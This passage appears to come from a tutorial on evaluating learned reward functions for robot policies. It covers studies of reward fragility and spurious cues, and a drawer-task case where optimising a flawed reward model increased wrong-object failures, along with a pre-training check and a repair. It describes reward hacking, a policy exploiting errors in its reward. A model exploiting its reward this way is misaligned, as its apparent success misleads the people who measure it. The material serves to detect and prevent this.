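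McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this failure with rewards learned from comparisons. In their main experiment, they trained a simulated two-legged body called HalfCheetah to run, alternating between training the policy and training the reward. They varied how long the policy trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. When the original policy trained longer between rounds, it performed better, but the new policies trained on the resulting rewards performed worse.

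Their explanation is that a good policy produces mostly good behaviour, so the reward network is trained on few examples of the progression from bad behaviour to good. A new policy starts out bad and so gets poor guidance from the network. Guided cost learning partly protects against this by keeping every earlier sample in its pool. A team that saves space by discarding the robot's clumsy first attempts would lose that protection.

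Averaging several reward networks helped in a second experiment, in which the agent was supposed to stay in the inner room of a small two-room world. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, and single networks sometimes gave very high rewards there by accident. Some of the new policies trained on a single network earned almost nothing, but with an average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks and true rewards were simple, and that the methods that helped there may not help at a larger scale.

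When a new policy fails, either the learned cost or the policy's training may be at fault. Tien and colleagues separated the two by also using the learned reward to score a policy trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the spinning arm scored 45.0 and the successful arm 3.4, so the optimiser had worked and the learned reward was wrong. In HalfCheetah with the largest dataset, the new policy scored 191 and the one trained on the true reward scored 816, so the optimiser had failed to find behaviour that the learned reward already rated higher. For the almond task, the right comparison is with the robot's own earlier good pours, since the demonstrations could have a low cost merely because a hand is in view.

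The length of training matters too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on corrected rewards performed well in a simulated pandemic and improved with more training. In a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during reward correction. The paper recommends training for the same length of time as during correction. That is sensible for getting a good policy, but a test should run longer, because a stronger optimiser will eventually find errors that a short run misses.

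Judging a method requires repeating the reward learning as well as the policy training, because both vary between runs. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with deliberate spurious cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water whose ripples settle when the agent stands still, so calm water correlates with having reached the goal. With standard preference learning, the final scores on the version with lava averaged 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues explain that the averages mostly reflect how many of the five learned rewards relied on the spurious cue.

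The team should also train the new policy in a changed setting, because a shaped reward like the one in the two-state example passes in its original setting but fails when the discount or the controls change. In the other three tasks of Chen and colleagues, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90% of the training episodes but can have any position or colour in the test. For pouring, the team could put the cup outside the area used in the demonstrations, then make it heavier, then replace the almonds with a liquid.

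Re-optimisation takes a lot of robot time and needs an independent measure of success. The success rate alone can miss a serious failure.

### How the score ranks the policy's own failures

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a reward model separated successes from failures well, and training on it raised the success rate, but the robot also became much more likely to act on the wrong object. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the robot opened the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres, and as a wrong-object failure if it opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further without completing the task.

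The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 simulated trials and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it for 5,040 episodes per run, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward at the end of each episode. They repeated the fine-tuning with rewards from RoboReward, from the step-by-step recipe that Robometer's developers recommend, and from the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

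| Reward used for fine-tuning | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The change of 1.6 points is within the margin of error. All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes, and so did three further runs.

The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm without further training. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the initial policy to 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's measure.

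Robometer's overall accuracy gave no warning. A common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is chance. For the initial policy's trials it was 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone it was only 0.539. These made up 72 of the 424 failures, and against the other 352 the AUROC was 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

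$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914\approx0.850$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

Luo and colleagues revealed the weakness more directly by rescoring the same recordings with the instruction to open the top drawer. Robometer still gave a higher average score to executions that had opened the middle drawer (0.75) than to those that had opened the top drawer (0.60). With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to about 0.01. The model evidently responds to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction names. This fits the trouble with wrong placements in the RRM-Bench-1K results.

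Why did both outcomes increase? Fine-tuning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)-\beta\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started. The probabilities have to add up to one, which brings in a constant $\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(\tau)$ to zero gives

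$$r(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}-\beta-\mu=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

So the best policy multiplies the probability of each thing the initial policy does by $e^{r/\beta}$. In an illustrative example with the real initial shares and $\beta = 0.5$, successes and wrong-object failures score 0.7 and all other failures score 0.2.

| Outcome | Initial share | Score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share × factor | New share |
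|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.172 | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.697 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.141 | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.572 | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.687 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 45% |

Both kinds of drawer-opening take their gains from the low-scoring failures. Under weak optimisation, the share of an outcome changes by approximately

$$p_0(c)\,\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}$$

where $\bar r_c$ is its mean score and $\bar r$ is the mean over all trials, here 0.36. An outcome therefore becomes more common whenever it scores above average, even if successes score higher still.

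Stronger optimisation (smaller $\beta$) can eventually reduce success. If wrong-object failures score 0.75 instead of 0.7, success rises to 30% at $\beta=0.5$ and 42% at $\beta=0.1$, but drops to 9% at $\beta=0.02$, when nearly every trial opens the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues saw a similar drop in a more restricted version of training, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 trials, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

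The formula leads to a check that needs no training:

1. Run the initial policy once, for between 120 and 512 trials in the paper's studies.
2. Label each trial as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. On a real robot, a person can do this from video.
3. Score all the trials with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the trials they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

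In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other trial. These failures had a mean score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 overall. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack mostly replaced a correct one. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted, before training, that wrong stacks would become more common only if the decoy was always in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% with that layout and fell from 18% to zero in two other arrangements.

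The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. The formula predicts amounts less accurately. For Robometer on the drawer task, it predicted 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, but the average increase over eight runs was 10.2 points. Fine-tuning also creates behaviour that the initial policy never showed, and reweighting old trials cannot predict that behaviour. The check covers only labelled types of failure.

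The test takes little effort, so a team that wants to fine-tune an existing policy should run it before re-optimising, then again on the resulting policy.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated episode, they put every object that the instruction does not name back in its initial position, rendered the frames again and scored the new frames. When the robot opens the upper drawer, the new frames show that it has moved nothing, and the mean score drops from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on this reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's measure. In the stacking task, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

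Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre. Training on this rule cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25. The initial policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule would have given those no reward.

The repair works in simulation, but it would miss some pouring mistakes. If the robot pours the almonds neatly into the wrong cup, the repair leaves them there because the instruction names them, and putting the cup back changes nothing because it is already in its place.

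### From symptoms to causes

Most results of these tests point to a particular earlier step, though several causes can occur together.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations cost much more than the training ones | The network memorised episodes | Number of demonstrations, regularisation |
| A new lamp or gripper colour shrinks the gap between good and bad pours | The cost uses a spurious feature | Image alignment, augmentation |
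| A hand on the arm makes a bad pour cheaper | The network learned to recognise demonstrations | Recording method, comparison data |
| Moving the target cup hardly changes the cost | The features leave out the cup | Inputs to the cost network |
| A new policy fails, with a lower cost than earlier good pours | The cost is wrong away from its data | Coverage of early and failed attempts |
| A new policy fails, with a higher cost than earlier good pours | The optimiser did not find good behaviour | Policy training |
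| A new policy works until the cup's weight or the liquid changes | The cost contains shaping or the old dynamics | Settings of the demonstrations, form of the cost |
| Wrong-object failures score above the trials they could replace | The model recognises the motion but not the object | Failure examples in the reward model's training, re-rendered frames |
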